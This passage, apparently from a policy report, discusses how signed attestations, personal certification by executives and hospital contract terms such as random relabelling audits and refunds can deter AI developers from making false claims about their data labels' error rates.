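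Whether an attestation deters a false claim depends on the penalty and the chance of discovery. If the claim would earn a developer $1 million, a single California penalty of $2,500 would not deter it even if discovery were certain. A cost of $15 million would deter it if the chance of discovery and punishment were above about 7%. A signature doesn't make anyone look for errors, so attestations deter best when a law or contract also gives somebody the right to look.

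A penalty also has little effect on people who expect to escape it. A start-up close to bankruptcy may risk a fine it could never pay. American accounting law deals with this by making individuals sign. Since 2002, chief executives of public companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. An AI company could have the head of its clinical team sign the claim about labels, provided she has the authority to examine the labels and to refuse to sign.

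Fear of penalties can also push honest developers into vague statements or silence. To counter this, the hospital's contract can specify the exact statement to be signed, let the hospital choose an auditor to relabel a random sample, and require a refund if the error rate exceeds the stated figure. A developer that knows its error rate can include the risk of a refund in its price, and these terms give developers that have never measured theirs a reason to do so.
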